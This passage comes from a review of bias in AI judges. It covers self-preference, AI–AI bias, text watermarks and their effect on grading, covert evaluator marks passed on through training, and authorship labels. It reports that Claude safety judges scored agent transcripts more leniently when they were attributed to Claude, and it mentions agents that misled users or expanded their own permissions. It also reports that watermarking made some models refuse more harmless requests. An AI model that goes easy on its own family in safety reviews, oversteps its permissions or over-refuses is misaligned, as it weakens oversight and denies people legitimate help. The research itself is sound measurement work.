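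There is less evidence from real leaderboards. With GPT-4 as the judge, AlpacaEval 2.0 ranked GPT-4 itself one place higher than a leaderboard based on human votes did, and it ranked three Vicuna models, which had learned from OpenAI models' output, an average of 1.33 places higher. These differences are too small, and involve too few models, to show that leakage matters more than self-preference. In a more informative test with human-labelled pairs, GPT-4's rate of choosing a related student's answer against the human verdict was 17.8 points higher than its rate of rejecting one against the human verdict.

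Models that interpret images show a similar pattern. In *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), four models based on Qwen favoured one another in nine of twelve combinations of judge and producer. LLaVA-1.5, an older open model, tended to favour its successors, which inherited much of its training process.

### A shared taste for machine-written text

Judges may also prefer machine-written text in general, including text by unrelated models. *AI–AI bias* (Laurito, Davis and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human-written descriptions were online shop advertisements for the products, abstracts for the papers and Wikipedia plot summaries for the films. Five models (GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B) wrote their own descriptions. The same models then read a human and a machine description of the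 same item, in both orders, and recommended one as if they described different items.

For comparison, 13 research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written the descriptions. The only machine-written descriptions they read were by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and unlike the models, they could say they had no preference. The table gives the share of choices that went to the machine-written description.

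| Items | Writer | Chosen by people | Chosen by models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Products | GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films | GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

The evidence is strongest for products, where the models wrote from a list of facts that GPT-4 had extracted from the human advertisement, so the two descriptions had much the same content. For films, the models received only the title and year and wrote from memory, so the summaries could differ in content as well as style.

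Yu (2025) argued in a letter, *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, that the models might be responding to style rather than the writer's identity, and that human text, especially by amateurs, might really be less polished. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Yu et al* that professionals often write product descriptions and that researchers work hard on their abstracts. They had also defined the bias as the amount by which models' preference for machine text exceeds people's, so any quality that people notice too would not count as bias. They accepted that the models might be reacting to style, perhaps through a "halo effect" in which the prose makes the product seem better. They consider that a fault as well, because an advertisement written in an AI's style does not make the product better.

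The reply deals well with the complaint about amateurs, but the measure of quality still depends on only six people for each type of item. A larger group might well change the modest differences for papers and films, though it is less likely to eliminate the 53-point gap on GPT-4's product descriptions.

### How much is left for a model's own text

The same five models wrote the descriptions and chose between them, so the results also show whether each model prefers its own. Żatuchin, whose company sells measurements of how AI systems describe brands, rebuilt the three tables from the 21,828 valid choices in the public data. He then used his matrix model to estimate the own-model premium, which is how much more models favour their own text.

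The premium for a model's own text was 1.3 percentage points for products, −1.0 for papers and 5.4 for films. Pooled, it was 1.9 points (p = 0.14, 95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The pooled test had an 80% chance of detecting a premium of 3.4 points, so it could easily have missed one of two points but probably not one of five. All five models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 77% to 95% of the time, 41 to 59 points more often than people did. Any preference for a model's own text was therefore much smaller than the models' shared preference for GPT-4's descriptions.

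Żatuchin got a different answer from a simpler analysis that treated every choice as independent. In that analysis, the pooled premium was 0.135 in log-odds with a standard error of 0.034, or 3.9 standard errors above zero. But choices by the same model about the same writer's text are not independent, because they share whatever is peculiar to that combination. For instance, in three runs comparing GPT-4's film summaries with human ones, GPT-3.5 chose the machine text 54%, 66% and 70% of the time. Across the tables, the results for such combinations varied about four times as much as random sampling of the choices would predict.

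The simpler analysis ignores these peculiarities, so its standard error is too small. With four times the variance, the standard error doubles and the result falls to about two standard errors above zero. Films also make up more than half of the choices and have the largest premium and the noisiest results. When Żatuchin gave the three tables equal weight and compared combinations instead of choices, the premium on the same log-odds scale was only 0.049 (p = 0.27).

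The order in which texts were shown could also have hidden a premium. Llama 3.1 70B decided 72% of the comparisons involving its own product descriptions by order, compared with 26% of those involving other models' descriptions. This lowered the rate at which it chose its own text from 83% to 63%. Across the four cases Żatuchin could check this way, however, order decided an average of 42% of comparisons involving a model's own text and 41% of those involving other models' text, and removing those comparisons barely changed the average premium.

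An older experiment did find that models tend to favour their own text over other models' text. In *Blinded by Generated Contexts*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2024) gave models questions with two passages, one retrieved from Wikipedia and one written by a model. Only one of the two led to the right answer. When it was the Wikipedia passage, models that had written the other passage themselves answered correctly only 15% to 22% of the time. Models also relied on passages by other models, but usually less than on their own. The exception was Llama 2 7B, which relied most on passages by the larger Llama 2 13B.

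From these results, Żatuchin calculated a premium of +0.148 (p = 0.042, the lowest value possible with four models). The scale runs from −1 to 1, so this corresponds to about 7 percentage points in how often a model followed its own passage. But when he estimated family preference separately, it was nearly as large as the preference for a model's own text (+0.163 against +0.203). With only two families, the family preference was not significant (p = 0.17).

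The extra preference for a model's own passages in this experiment may also reflect agreement more than authorship, since those passages usually repeat information the model has already learned. Laurito and colleagues' descriptions mostly avoid this problem because they contain no competing answers to a question. Tan and colleagues found that the general preference for machine-written passages persisted when the passages contradicted the model's own knowledge. They attributed much of this general preference to the machine-written passages being more similar to the question and the Wikipedia passages often being cut off partway through a thought.

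### Using a different model as judge

Using another model from the same family as the judge is a poor safeguard against bias. In Awuni and colleagues' experiment, the bias was still 6.7 points even though no judge scored its own answers. In the medical study, judges seem to have favoured answers from models in their own family almost as much as their own answers.

It is better to use a judge from a different developer than the model being scored. *CoEval* (2026), a system for ranking models on custom tasks, excludes any judge from the same company as the model it is scoring. This keeps ordinary family preference out of the scores, but it doesn't cover a model that one company trained on another company's output. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (2026), an evaluation of an AI dental hygiene coach, therefore includes two checks. One is for judges that favour student models from their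 own family, and the other is for a Claude judge that favours student models trained on text by Claude. The study counts a difference as bias only if it is clear in comparison with a control judge. For the family check, the control judge comes from neither student model's family. Outsiders can rarely run the second check on commercial models, because most developers don't disclose their training data.

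When a judge grades answers for correctness, its developer matters less than whether it makes the same mistakes as the model it is judging. Goel and colleagues' measure can estimate this overlap in mistakes from a set of multiple-choice questions. Giving the judge a reference solution helps more directly, because the judge no longer has to rely on its own knowledge.

Switching to a different model as judge helps least when comparing human and machine writing. In Laurito and colleagues' data, the four models other than GPT-4 each chose GPT-4's product descriptions over human-written ones at least 77% of the time, while people did so 36% of the time. Anyone who uses a model to choose between human and machine writing therefore needs human judgments to check it against. The models' shared preference matters less when every candidate is a language model, because all of them benefit from it, though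 not equally. The five models chose GPT-3.5's product descriptions only 55% to 76% of the time.

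## Watermarks and their effect on grading

Switching to another company's judge does not remove cues that a developer deliberately puts into its model's text. Since 2 August 2026, Article 50 of the EU AI Act has required providers of generative AI to mark their output in a machine-readable way. *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) reports that about 190 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google and Microsoft, have signed a voluntary code of practice that accepts watermarks as one way to comply. Google has watermarked the text in its Gemini products since 2024.

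In August 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* announced a watermark for all future Claude models in every country. Users cannot turn it off. By early December, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models with the watermark, including older ones such as Claude Opus 3. AI evaluators therefore now read a lot of marked text, and Claude judges also write it. Whether the watermark can affect a score depends on how it works.

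### A list of favoured words

Kirchenbauer and colleagues published the best-known early method in 2023. Before the model chooses each word, the software does the following:

1. It combines a secret key with the preceding word or words to get a number that looks random but is always the same for the same input.
2. It uses this number to split the vocabulary into a "green" list and a "red" list.
3. It adds a constant, δ, to the model's raw score for every green word, which multiplies that word's odds against any red word by e^δ.
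4. It draws the next word from the altered probabilities.

Anyone with the key can rebuild the lists and count the green words. If green words make up a fraction γ of the vocabulary, and s of a text's T words are green, the test statistic is

z = (s − γT)/√(γ(1 − γ)T)

With γ = 1/2, a 200-word text would have about 100 green words by chance. If it has 130, z is 4.2, which is strong evidence of the watermark.

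A judge without the key can't count the green-list words, but it may still react to the wording. A green-list watermark promotes some words that the model would rarely have chosen, which makes the text less predictable. In *Analyzing and Evaluating Unbiased Language Model Watermark*, Wu, Cui and colleagues (2025) found that summaries had an average perplexity of 6.39 without a watermark, 6.85 with δ = 1 and 8.37 with δ = 2. If judges reward familiar wording, a strong green-list watermark should lower a text's scores, even when the judge is the model that wrote it.

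### A different source of randomness

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. It relies on the fact that a model normally uses a random number to choose between plausible next words. In Anthropic's example, the sentence "The weather today was cold and…" could continue with "overcast" or "grey". SynthID-Text makes this choice with a tournament, which Desyatirikov (2026), in *Watermark Claims Under Test*, describes:

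1. The software draws a set of candidate words from the model's own probabilities. A likely word can appear several times.
2. For each round, a secret key and the last few words of the text give every candidate a value of 0 or 1.
3. The candidates compete in pairs. The one with the higher value wins, and a random draw settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next word.

A detector with the keys calculates the same values for a finished text. The values average about 1/2 in unmarked text and more in marked text.

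Suppose a model gives "grey" a probability of 90% and "overcast" 10%. In a one-round tournament with two candidates, if the key favours only "overcast", that word wins unless both candidates are "grey", so its probability is 1 − 0.9², or 19%. If the key favours only "grey", "overcast" wins only when both candidates are "overcast", so its probability is 0.1², or 1%. The table compares these probabilities with those from a green list that has δ = 2 and covers half the vocabulary.

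| Words that the key favours | Chance of "overcast" with a green list | Chance of "overcast" with a tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Both or neither | 10% | 10% |
| Only "overcast" | 45% | 19% |
| Only "grey" | 1.5% | 1% |
| Average over all keys | 17% | 10% |

The first row covers half of all keys, and the next two rows cover a quarter each. On average, the green list makes the rarer word more common than the model intended, while the tournament leaves its frequency unchanged. Wu and colleagues write the general condition as

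E[P_W(y | x, k)] = P_M(y | x)

where P_M is the model's own probability of writing y after the text x, P_W is the probability with the watermark, and the average is over the keys k. If a whole answer meets this condition, its expected score from any judge is the same with the watermark as without it, provided that the judge's scoring doesn't depend on the key. This holds even for a very biased judge. A judge that dislikes the word "overcast" will encounter it equally often either way.

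SynthID-Text also has a stronger setting that distorts the probabilities. Anthropic says its own version changes only the source of the randomness, but Nemecek and colleagues point out that outsiders can't inspect the settings.

### Where the guarantee weakens

The guarantee is an average over keys, but a provider may use one key for a long time. This matters little in varied text, because the preceding words keep changing and the watermark favours different words each time. SynthID-Text also leaves a word unmarked if the same few words came before an earlier word in that text.

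The guarantee fails when a model answers the same prompt repeatedly with the same key. Wu and colleagues proved that no detectable watermark can then preserve the model's original distribution of answers. The extreme case is the Gumbel watermark, which also changes only the source of randomness. With a fixed seed, it gives the same answer every time, as Verma, Phan and Trivedi (2025) note in *Watermarking Degrades Alignment in Language Models*. If a benchmark averages ten answers to each question, ten marked answers may be so similar that they carry little more information than one. The producer's score then depends more on luck, but the judge has not favoured anyone. Providers can reduce the problem by varying the seed.

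Different prompts can cause a similar problem if the same words come just before an important choice, such as a judge's verdict. Many judges end with a fixed phrase followed by "A" or "B", so a watermarked judge with a fixed key might lean towards the same letter in every close comparison. That would look like position bias, and judging each pair in both orders would mostly cancel it. No published study seems to have measured this effect. Anthropic says it doesn't apply the watermark where only one word would be correct, but that exception may not cover close verdicts.

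Desyatirikov's audit of Claude suggests that a fixed context can greatly shift a model's choice. The prompts asked Claude to write a sentence containing a 40-digit number and complete it with one of four fruits. Only the last digit of the number varied within each set of prompts. For Claude Fable 5.1, which had the watermark, changing that digit moved the average share of the model's favourite fruit by up to 57 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, which were then unmarked, the figures were 7 and 12 points. After Anthropic added the watermark to Sonnet 5, its figure rose to 47 points, and the digits affected its choices in much the same way as Fable's (a correlation of 0.86), which suggests that the two models share watermark keys.

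The audit's planned verdict was nevertheless inconclusive. Fable refused 44% of the requests, and refused more often for some digits than for others. An unmarked Qwen model showed a shift of 59 points, so a large shift alone doesn't prove that a watermark is present. Haiku 4.5 still showed almost no shift after Anthropic listed it as marked. The change in Sonnet 5 is the best evidence, because the model was compared with itself and refused no requests.

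### Early tests of watermarked text

In the first experiments, judges gave watermarked text much lower scores, mostly because the watermarks had damaged it. Singh and Zou (2023), in *New Evaluation Metrics Capture Quality Degradation due to LLM Watermarking*, had Llama 2 7B continue the openings of encyclopedia articles, news stories and scientific abstracts, with and without a green-list watermark. GPT-3.5 preferred the unwatermarked continuation 67.4% of the time and the watermarked one 25.5% of the time; the rest were ties. The watermarked texts lost most on coherence, depth and use of examples.

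That test used a strong watermark (δ = 4), which multiplies a green word's odds by about 55. When Singh and Zou lowered δ to 2, the judge found much less difference between the texts. GPT-3.5 had written neither text, and GPT-4 and Llama 2 also preferred the unmarked versions, so favouritism towards a producer is an unlikely explanation.

Singh and Zou got almost the same result, 67.5% to 25.3%, with a watermark designed to leave the probabilities unchanged. This seems to contradict the guarantee, but they used one fixed key for all the texts. A simple classifier without the key could pick out these marked texts more than 80% of the time, compared with 71% for the green-list ones. That should not be possible if the marked texts had the same distribution as ordinary ones. One marked text in their paper begins as an advertisement for land and turns into a profile of an Australian prime minister.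 The fixed key, or a fault in the implementation, had probably changed the writing.

The drop was even larger in Tu, Sun and colleagues' *WaterBench* (2024), which tested four green-list methods. GPT-4 compared answers from Llama 2 7B with those of an older OpenAI model. Llama's win rate was 54.7% without a watermark and between 0.2% and 1.1% with one. Tu and colleagues had set the watermarks to be detectable in about 95% of texts across nine tasks. Some of these tasks had answers only a few words long, which need a very strong bias towards green words to be marked reliably.

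Two other results show that this was a loss of quality. GPT-4's verdicts agreed well with those of three human annotators (a kappa above 0.6). Llama's score on factual questions also fell, from 17.8 to between 5.0 and 13.6, and a formula computes that score by comparing answers with a reference, without a judge.

### Reward scores and refusals

Verma and colleagues tested whether watermarks also affect the behaviour that developers train into their models. They applied green-list and Gumbel watermarks to seven models with 1.5 to 27 billion parameters. For an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, stronger watermarks led to lower scores from a reward model. GPT-4o-mini also rated the answers as less truthful, with a larger drop for green-list watermarks than for Gumbel watermarks.

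The effects on safety differed between models. Phi-3-Mini refused harmless requests 14.2% more often with the green-list watermark and 43.5% more often with the Gumbel watermark. Qwen2-7B refused fewer harmless requests with either watermark but gave more unsafe answers. The watermarks changed what the models wrote, so a judge that noticed these differences would be grading correctly. Most of the damage disappeared when Verma and colleagues generated two to four watermarked answers and kept the one that a reward model scored highest.

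Phi-3-Mini's large change with Gumbel is surprising, because that watermark should leave the distribution of single answers unchanged. Verma and colleagues attribute such effects to the watermark's limits on random sampling. Another possible cause, which they did not test, is that every answer begins after the same formatting marker. A fixed key may therefore favour the same opening words each time, and those words often determine whether the answer is a refusal.

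These tests also used a temperature of 1.0, which makes a model's choices fairly random. The losses became noticeable only at temperatures above 0.6, and many products use about 0.7.

### SynthID-Text in 2026

In September 2026, Nemecek and colleagues ran a test more relevant to today's products. They used the public version of SynthID-Text, in the setting that should not distort single answers, with Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. Each model answered 500 open-ended questions three times: with the watermark, without it but with the same random seed, and without it and with a different seed. The third answer showed how much two ordinary answers differ by chance.

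The watermark lowered average perplexity by 0.3% for both Gemma and Llama. A judge from the same family as the writer compared the marked and unmarked answers in both orders and rated most pairs as ties. The marked answers' win rate was 50.1% for Gemma (95% interval 48.4% to 51.8%) and 51.5% for Llama (49.0% to 54.0%). These results rule out the large losses seen in the early experiments, but not a preference of one or two percentage points.

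On programming problems, 61.8% of Gemma's marked programs passed their tests, compared with 61.4% of its unmarked ones. Llama's pass rate fell from 63.8% to 60.7% with the watermark, a small but statistically significant drop. Code leaves few choices for a watermark to alter, and at least a quarter of the programs were identical with and without it. Even with the key, the detector could barely distinguish marked programs from unmarked ones, so a judge without the key is unlikely to react to the watermark in code.

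The evidence on commercial models comes from their providers. Google compared users' ratings of nearly 20 million watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini responses and found no significant difference. Anthropic reports that watermarking had no effect on the content, creativity or readability of Claude's text in its internal tests. But it has not released pairs of answers with and without the watermark, so outsiders can't repeat the comparison.

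Judges sometimes prefer the watermarked text. In *Look It Up*, Janas, Morawiecki and Pieprzyk (2026) used a very strong green-list watermark (δ = 6) on product reviews and social media posts by Mistral 7B, then asked Gemma 4 31B which text was more believable as human writing. At 127 tokens, it chose the watermarked text 49.0% of the time and the unmarked text 39.7% of the time; at 200 tokens, the figures were 53.7% and 43.4%.

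In a separate check on text by Llama 2, the same kind of watermark raised the median perplexity from 4.22 to 9.58. Janas and colleagues suggest that less predictable wording may have made the reviews look less machine-written, which would help on this criterion even if it hurt on others. However, the model sampled its words at random for the unmarked texts, while for the marked ones it always took the highest-scoring word after the watermark had adjusted the scores. The watermark may therefore not account for the whole difference.

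### A provider's own watermark

No published study seems to have tested whether a judge favours text with its own provider's watermark. Popov mentions the watermark as a possible influence, but his experiments did not compare watermarked and unwatermarked versions of the same model's text. Nemecek and colleagues used a judge from the same model family as the writer, but they added the watermark themselves, so the judge had no earlier exposure to it.

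A commercial judge whose developer trained it on watermarked text from earlier models could have learned which words tend to follow which phrases under the developer's key. In 2024, Sander and colleagues showed that training on watermarked text can leave a detectable trace in the new model, and they called such watermarks "radioactive". Because the training text was written with one particular key, the model can learn the words that key favours even if the watermark causes no distortion on average. Those words would then be slightly more familiar to the model when it acts as a judge. This would be a special case of preference leakage, since the judge would reward traces of its own training data.

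Watermarks would probably have only a small effect on grading. The words that a watermarking key makes more likely depend on the few words before them, four in the default version that Desyatirikov tested. Most four-word sequences are rare, so a judge could learn the pattern only for common phrases. Self-preference also existed long before providers watermarked their text, so a watermark is not needed to explain it.

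A good test would separate this reaction from a loss of quality. Let own(·) be the average score from the provider's judge and other(·) the average score from judges by companies with different keys. The quantity of interest is

[own(marked) − own(unmarked)] − [other(marked) − other(unmarked)]

If the watermark makes a text worse, the provider's judge and the other judges should lower its score by about the same amount, and the result should be close to zero. If the provider's judge likes the watermark itself, the result should be positive. Suppose the watermark lowers the other judges' score from 7.0 to 6.8 but leaves the provider's judge at 7.0. The watermark has lowered the text's quality by 0.2 points, and the provider's judge has offset this by adding 0.2 points for the watermark.

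Providers could run this test easily because they can turn the watermark off. Anthropic added the watermark to models already in use, so outsiders could take answers Sonnet 5 wrote before the change, collect new answers to the same prompts, and have Claude and non-Claude judges score both sets. This would work only if nothing else about Sonnet 5 had changed in the meantime.

### A mark that passes through scores

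*Radioactive Feedback* (Li, Li and colleagues, October 2026) showed that an evaluator can also leave a mark on a model that has never read any of its text. In the experiments, a student model writes answers, an evaluator returns only a score for each, and the student trains to score higher. The evaluator's owner first registers a secret set of preferences between features that don't affect correctness. For example, the evaluator may prefer answers that conclude with "So" to answers that conclude with "Therefore".

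The evaluator works out an ordinary score, r, from 0 to 100. If r is at least 60 and the answer shows one of the two features, the score it returns is

r + 5cφ

where cφ is +1 if the answer has the preferred feature and −1 if it has the other one. Scores stay between 0 and 100. Two solutions that each deserve 80 would therefore receive 85 and 75. A solution that deserves 95 would still beat one that deserves 80, because the adjustment can change the gap between two answers by at most 10 points.

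Small adjustments can have a large effect because of the training method, GRPO. It compares several answers to the same prompt and divides the differences in their scores by the spread of the scores. When all the answers are equally good, their scores differ only by the secret adjustment, so after the division a gap of a few points can produce as strong a training signal as a much larger one.

Li and colleagues compared students trained this way with students trained on ordinary scores. With a single secret preference, the students' correct answers agreed with it more often, by 6.0 to 64.9 percentage points depending on the student and the test. The share of correct answers changed by only −0.3 to +2.1 points. With four preferences at once, agreement rose by 7.6 to 15.4 points in all nine pairings of student and evaluator. The largest increase was for a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 student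 with GPT-6 Astra as the evaluator. The secret preferences in that pairing were between methods of solving a problem, such as algebraic and purely geometric proofs, so the mark is not limited to surface style.

The owner can later identify a marked student from its answers alone. In two of the settings, Li and colleagues compared eight marked students with 100 reference models from the same families, and every marked student matched the secret preferences more than any reference model did. None of 40 models from other families crossed the detection threshold. Further training on ordinary data weakened the preferences for surface features but did not remove them, and it hardly affected the preferences for solution methods. Training aimed at removing the mark cut the Qwen3 student's 15.4 points to 1.8.

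If the same evaluator later grades the student with its secret preferences still active, it will tend to give the student's answers a few undeserved points. Li and colleagues added these preferences on purpose, but training would pass on an accidental preference in the same way. An evaluator that favored "So" over "Therefore" would train its students to write "So" and then score them higher for it.

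## Being told who wrote the text

A judge can also learn who produced a text from information outside the text, either a stated name or the text's place in a conversation. Researchers test whether this information affects scores with a label swap, which changes the stated producer but not the text, so neither quality nor familiar wording can explain a consistent change in score.

The basic measurement is the average score with one label minus the average score with another. Suppose a text scores 7.0 when labelled as the judge's own work and 6.5 when labelled as a rival's. The half-point difference comes from the labels, but the judge could be rewarding itself, penalising the rival or both. If the same text scores 6.9 with no label, most of the difference is a penalty on the rival. Better designs therefore include an unlabelled condition. Some also test each label on texts where it is true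 and texts where it is false, to show whether the real producer also matters.

### "Your own" and "another language model"

A model's name also conveys its reputation, so the second experiment in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* used no names. The ten judges scored sets of 20 story elements, such as events or characters, that a model had picked from a shared list of 200. The sets contained none of that model's own wording, so a judge could not identify the producer by writing style. For each judge, the researchers matched 40 of its own sets with 40 from other models that it had scored almost the same without labels. The judge then scored every set three times labeled as "your own selection" and three times labeled as the work of "another language model".

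On a seven-point scale, the "own" label raised scores by 0.53 points for originality, 0.57 for dimensionality (how far the elements depend on one another), 0.29 for coherence and 0.32 for tellability (whether there is a story worth telling). Whether the label was true made no difference. The judges' own sets and other models' sets both averaged about 4.9 under the "own" label and about 4.5 under the other label.

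All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label, but for different reasons. The table compares the scores that five of them gave with and without labels.

| Judge | Change with "own" label | Change with "another model" label |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +0.30 | −0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | +0.28 | −0.02 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +0.44 | +0.10 |
| GPT-5.5 | −0.02 | −0.34 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | −0.19 | −0.38 |

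Like Gemini, five more judges both favored themselves and penalized other models. On a leaderboard, Opus's bonus for itself and GPT-5.5's penalty for others would have much the same effect. In a safety review, the effects would differ, because the bonus hides the judge's own faults and the penalty exaggerates other models' faults.

When the same judges saw no labels, they showed no significant self-preference on average, so the bias came from the labels rather than the sets themselves. In Popov's experiment with filenames, by contrast, the text mattered more than the label. The materials probably explain the difference, because an essay gives a judge much more to assess besides the label than a bare list of story elements does.

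A follow-up with fuller texts supports this. The ten models wrote 90 research proposals, and Claude Haiku 4.5, which was not one of the judges, rewrote them all in a common style. On scales from 1 to 10, the "own" label raised the overall score by only 0.20 points. It raised novelty by 0.24 and excitement by 0.21 but lowered feasibility by 0.12. The judges seem to have taken the label as a sign that a proposal was more daring and a little less practical, since simply favoring their own work would have raised every score.

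### Names with reputations

In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025) used the names of real models. ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each wrote ten short blog posts, one per title. The same models then chose the best post for each title and rated every post for coherence, informativeness and conciseness. They did this without names, with the true names, and with the names swapped in two ways so that every post carried another model's name.

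All the judges tended to choose posts more often under Claude's name and less often under Gemini's. Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without names, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. Gemini chose its own posts 45.3% of the time without names, 11.3% under its own name and 51.4% under Claude's. When the true names were shown, ChatGPT chose Claude's posts 11 percentage points more often and its own 5.3 percentage points less often. Across the experiment, false names changed votes by up to 50 percentage points and ratings by up to 12 points out of 100.

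Self-preference can't explain why a judge stops choosing its own posts when it sees its own name. Reputation can, because judges who go by reputation should all agree about which names are good. But the size of the effect for any one name is uncertain. Each rotation changed all three names at once, and the three posts competed for the same votes, so a post could gain just because a competitor now carried Gemini's name. For example, Claude chose its own posts 54.2% of the time when they carried ChatGPT's name, more than with no names, but ChatGPT's posts carried Gemini's name in that rotation. With only ten titles, a few posts could also change the results a good deal.

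### Human and machine labels

The largest label effect measured on a broad set of models comes from labelling a text as written by a person or a machine. Haverals and Martin measured it in *The Human-Authorship Halo* (2026), using human texts from Raymond Queneau's *Exercises in Style*, a book that retells one trivial incident on a bus in 99 styles. They took 30 of the styles from Barbara Wright's English translation and had models write their own versions from a plain account of the incident. A judge saw Queneau's version and a model's, and chose the one that better matched the style. The two versions had no labels, correct labels, or swapped labels that presented the model's version as human and Queneau's as machine-written.

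| Judges | Chose the AI text, no labels | Chose it, correct labels | Chose it, reversed labels | Effect of reversal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 556 people | 55.3% | 47.8% | 61.5% | 13.7 points |
| 13 models | 49.4% | 29.8% | 64.1% | 34.3 points |
| 14 models, texts by all 14 | 54.5% | 39.9% | 65.7% | 25.8 points |

The first two rows use texts by GPT-4. The third, with 17,596 judgments, shows that the effect does not depend on GPT-4's writing. Comparison with the unlabelled condition shows that both sets of labels contributed. In the third row, the AI text lost 14.6 points with correct labels and gained 11.2 with reversed ones.

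The first labels named Queneau, a celebrated author, so his prestige could have caused part of the effect. Haverals and Martin therefore repeated the test with the labels "AI-authored" and "Human-authored", and then with "written by an award-winning AI" and "written by a human". The effect stayed about the same size. That rules out Queneau's fame as the main cause, though a judge may still have recognised his text.

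One of the styles was a lipogram, a text that avoids a chosen letter, in this case "e". Wright's translation never breaks the rule, and GPT-4's version breaks it nine times. The models chose GPT-4's version in 11 of 38 cases when the labels were correct and in 23 of 36 when they were reversed, and some of them then praised it for leaving out the letter. People chose it less often when the labels were reversed, in 6 of 33 cases compared with 12 of 31. These numbers are small, but they show that a label can sway a judge even when the judge could check the text by counting the e's.

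The judges' written reasons also changed with the labels. Haverals and Martin compared 5,846 pairs of verdicts in which one model had judged the same two texts, once with correct labels and once with reversed ones. The verdict flipped in 32.5% of pairs. When the reasons in both verdicts cited the style's formal rules, they cited them in favor of different texts in 30% of pairs, compared with 9% for clarity. For instance, Claude Sonnet 4 praised Queneau's invented science-fiction vocabulary under correct labels but faulted the same words as excessive under reversed labels. A judge's plausible explanation is therefore weak evidence that the label didn't decide the verdict.

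These results can be reconciled with those of Laurito and colleagues, whose models saw no labels and chose machine-written product descriptions far more often than people did. A judge can like the way machines write and still mark a text down when told that a machine wrote it.

### Agreement with a stated author

The biggest study by number of judgments found almost no difference between human and machine labels. In *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models* (Germani and Spitale, 2025), four models (o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, Grok 2 and Mistral) wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics, such as vaccination and the war in Ukraine. Each model then rated how much it agreed with every statement, as a percentage, in ten conditions, for a total of 192,000 assessments. One condition had no label. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a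 person from China, France or the United States, to an unspecified LLM, or to one of the four models by name.

Attributing a statement to an LLM lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok, and raised it by 0.60 for o3-mini. These effects, all under one point, are too small to justify Spitale's description of the pattern as "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content" in the University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*. The three models that marked LLMs down also marked "a person" down slightly, and they gave their highest scores when no author was named.

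Three of the four models also agreed less with statements when told they had written them, while o3-mini agreed slightly more. But the direction could change with the topic. On the origin of COVID-19, Mistral's agreement was 98.3% for statements attributed to itself and about 95% for statements attributed to the other models.

Nationality mattered much more. Compared with no label, attributing statements to "a person from China" lowered DeepSeek's agreement by 6.2 points overall and by 24.4 points on international politics. Grok's agreement fell by 14.2 points on international politics. DeepSeek's agreement with one statement in favour of Taiwan's independence was 85% when it was attributed to "a person" and 0% when it was attributed to "a person from China", with the explanation that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle. Grok's agreement with a statement in favour of universal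 public healthcare was 95% for "a person" and 0% for "a person from the USA", with the explanation that the statement did not fit the American system.

Germani and Spitale conclude that the models evaluated the statement from the viewpoint they expected its author to hold. If so, the label led them to judge whether such a person would say it rather than whether it was right. This would also explain a case that looks like self-criticism. DeepSeek scored another statement on Taiwan, written by Grok, at 50% with no label and at 0% when told that DeepSeek itself had written it. It gave the lower score because the statement contradicted Chinese policy, so the score is not evidence that DeepSeek thought poorly of its own writing.

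Agreement without labels was also above 90% for most pairings of judge and writer. Labels could lower these scores much more than they could raise them, so this study would tend to detect penalties and miss favouritism.

### Anthropic's tests of its own judges

Anthropic uses Claude models to review one another for safety, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April, describes a test of whether they score Claude more leniently than other models. A small model that was not one of the judges wrote transcripts of an AI agent at work, so no judge could be influenced by recognizing its own writing. In some transcripts, the agent took unacceptable actions, such as misleading the user or expanding its own permissions. Each judge used a ten-point scale to score how safely the agent had behaved. The prompt attributed the same transcript to Claude in one condition and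 to another company's leading model in the other.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient with transcripts attributed to Claude, particularly when the system prompt (the standing instructions at the start of a conversation) included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured Claude by less than 0.2 points. Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticeably favoured Claude in three of the four versions of the test. An earlier version of Mythos Preview favoured Claude by less than 0.1 points, which was not significantly different from zero.

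The bias has varied among later models. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports that Claude Opus 4.7 rated transcripts more favourably when told that Claude had produced them, but that Mythos 5 showed no significant bias. The September *System Card* (2026) for their successors reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 to show a clear bias, though of only 0.1 points out of ten.

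An average change of 0.1 points would rarely alter the outcome of a safety review. It could still matter for transcripts close to a threshold, or if a few scores changed a lot while many didn't change at all. The design compares Claude's name only with a rival's, with no unlabelled condition, so it can't distinguish leniency towards Claude from harshness towards competitors. It also tests only what a judge does when explicitly told who the author is.

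### Authorship implied by position

A conversation can identify the producer without naming anyone, because whatever stands in the assistant's turns appears to be the model's own earlier output. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, used this to compare three ways of asking a model to rate an action, such as a change to a program:

- In the baseline, the action appears inside the user's message in a new conversation, and the user asks for a rating.
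- In the previous-turn format, the action stands in the assistant's last turn, and the user then asks for a rating.
- In the same-turn format, the model produces the action and rates it within a single reply.

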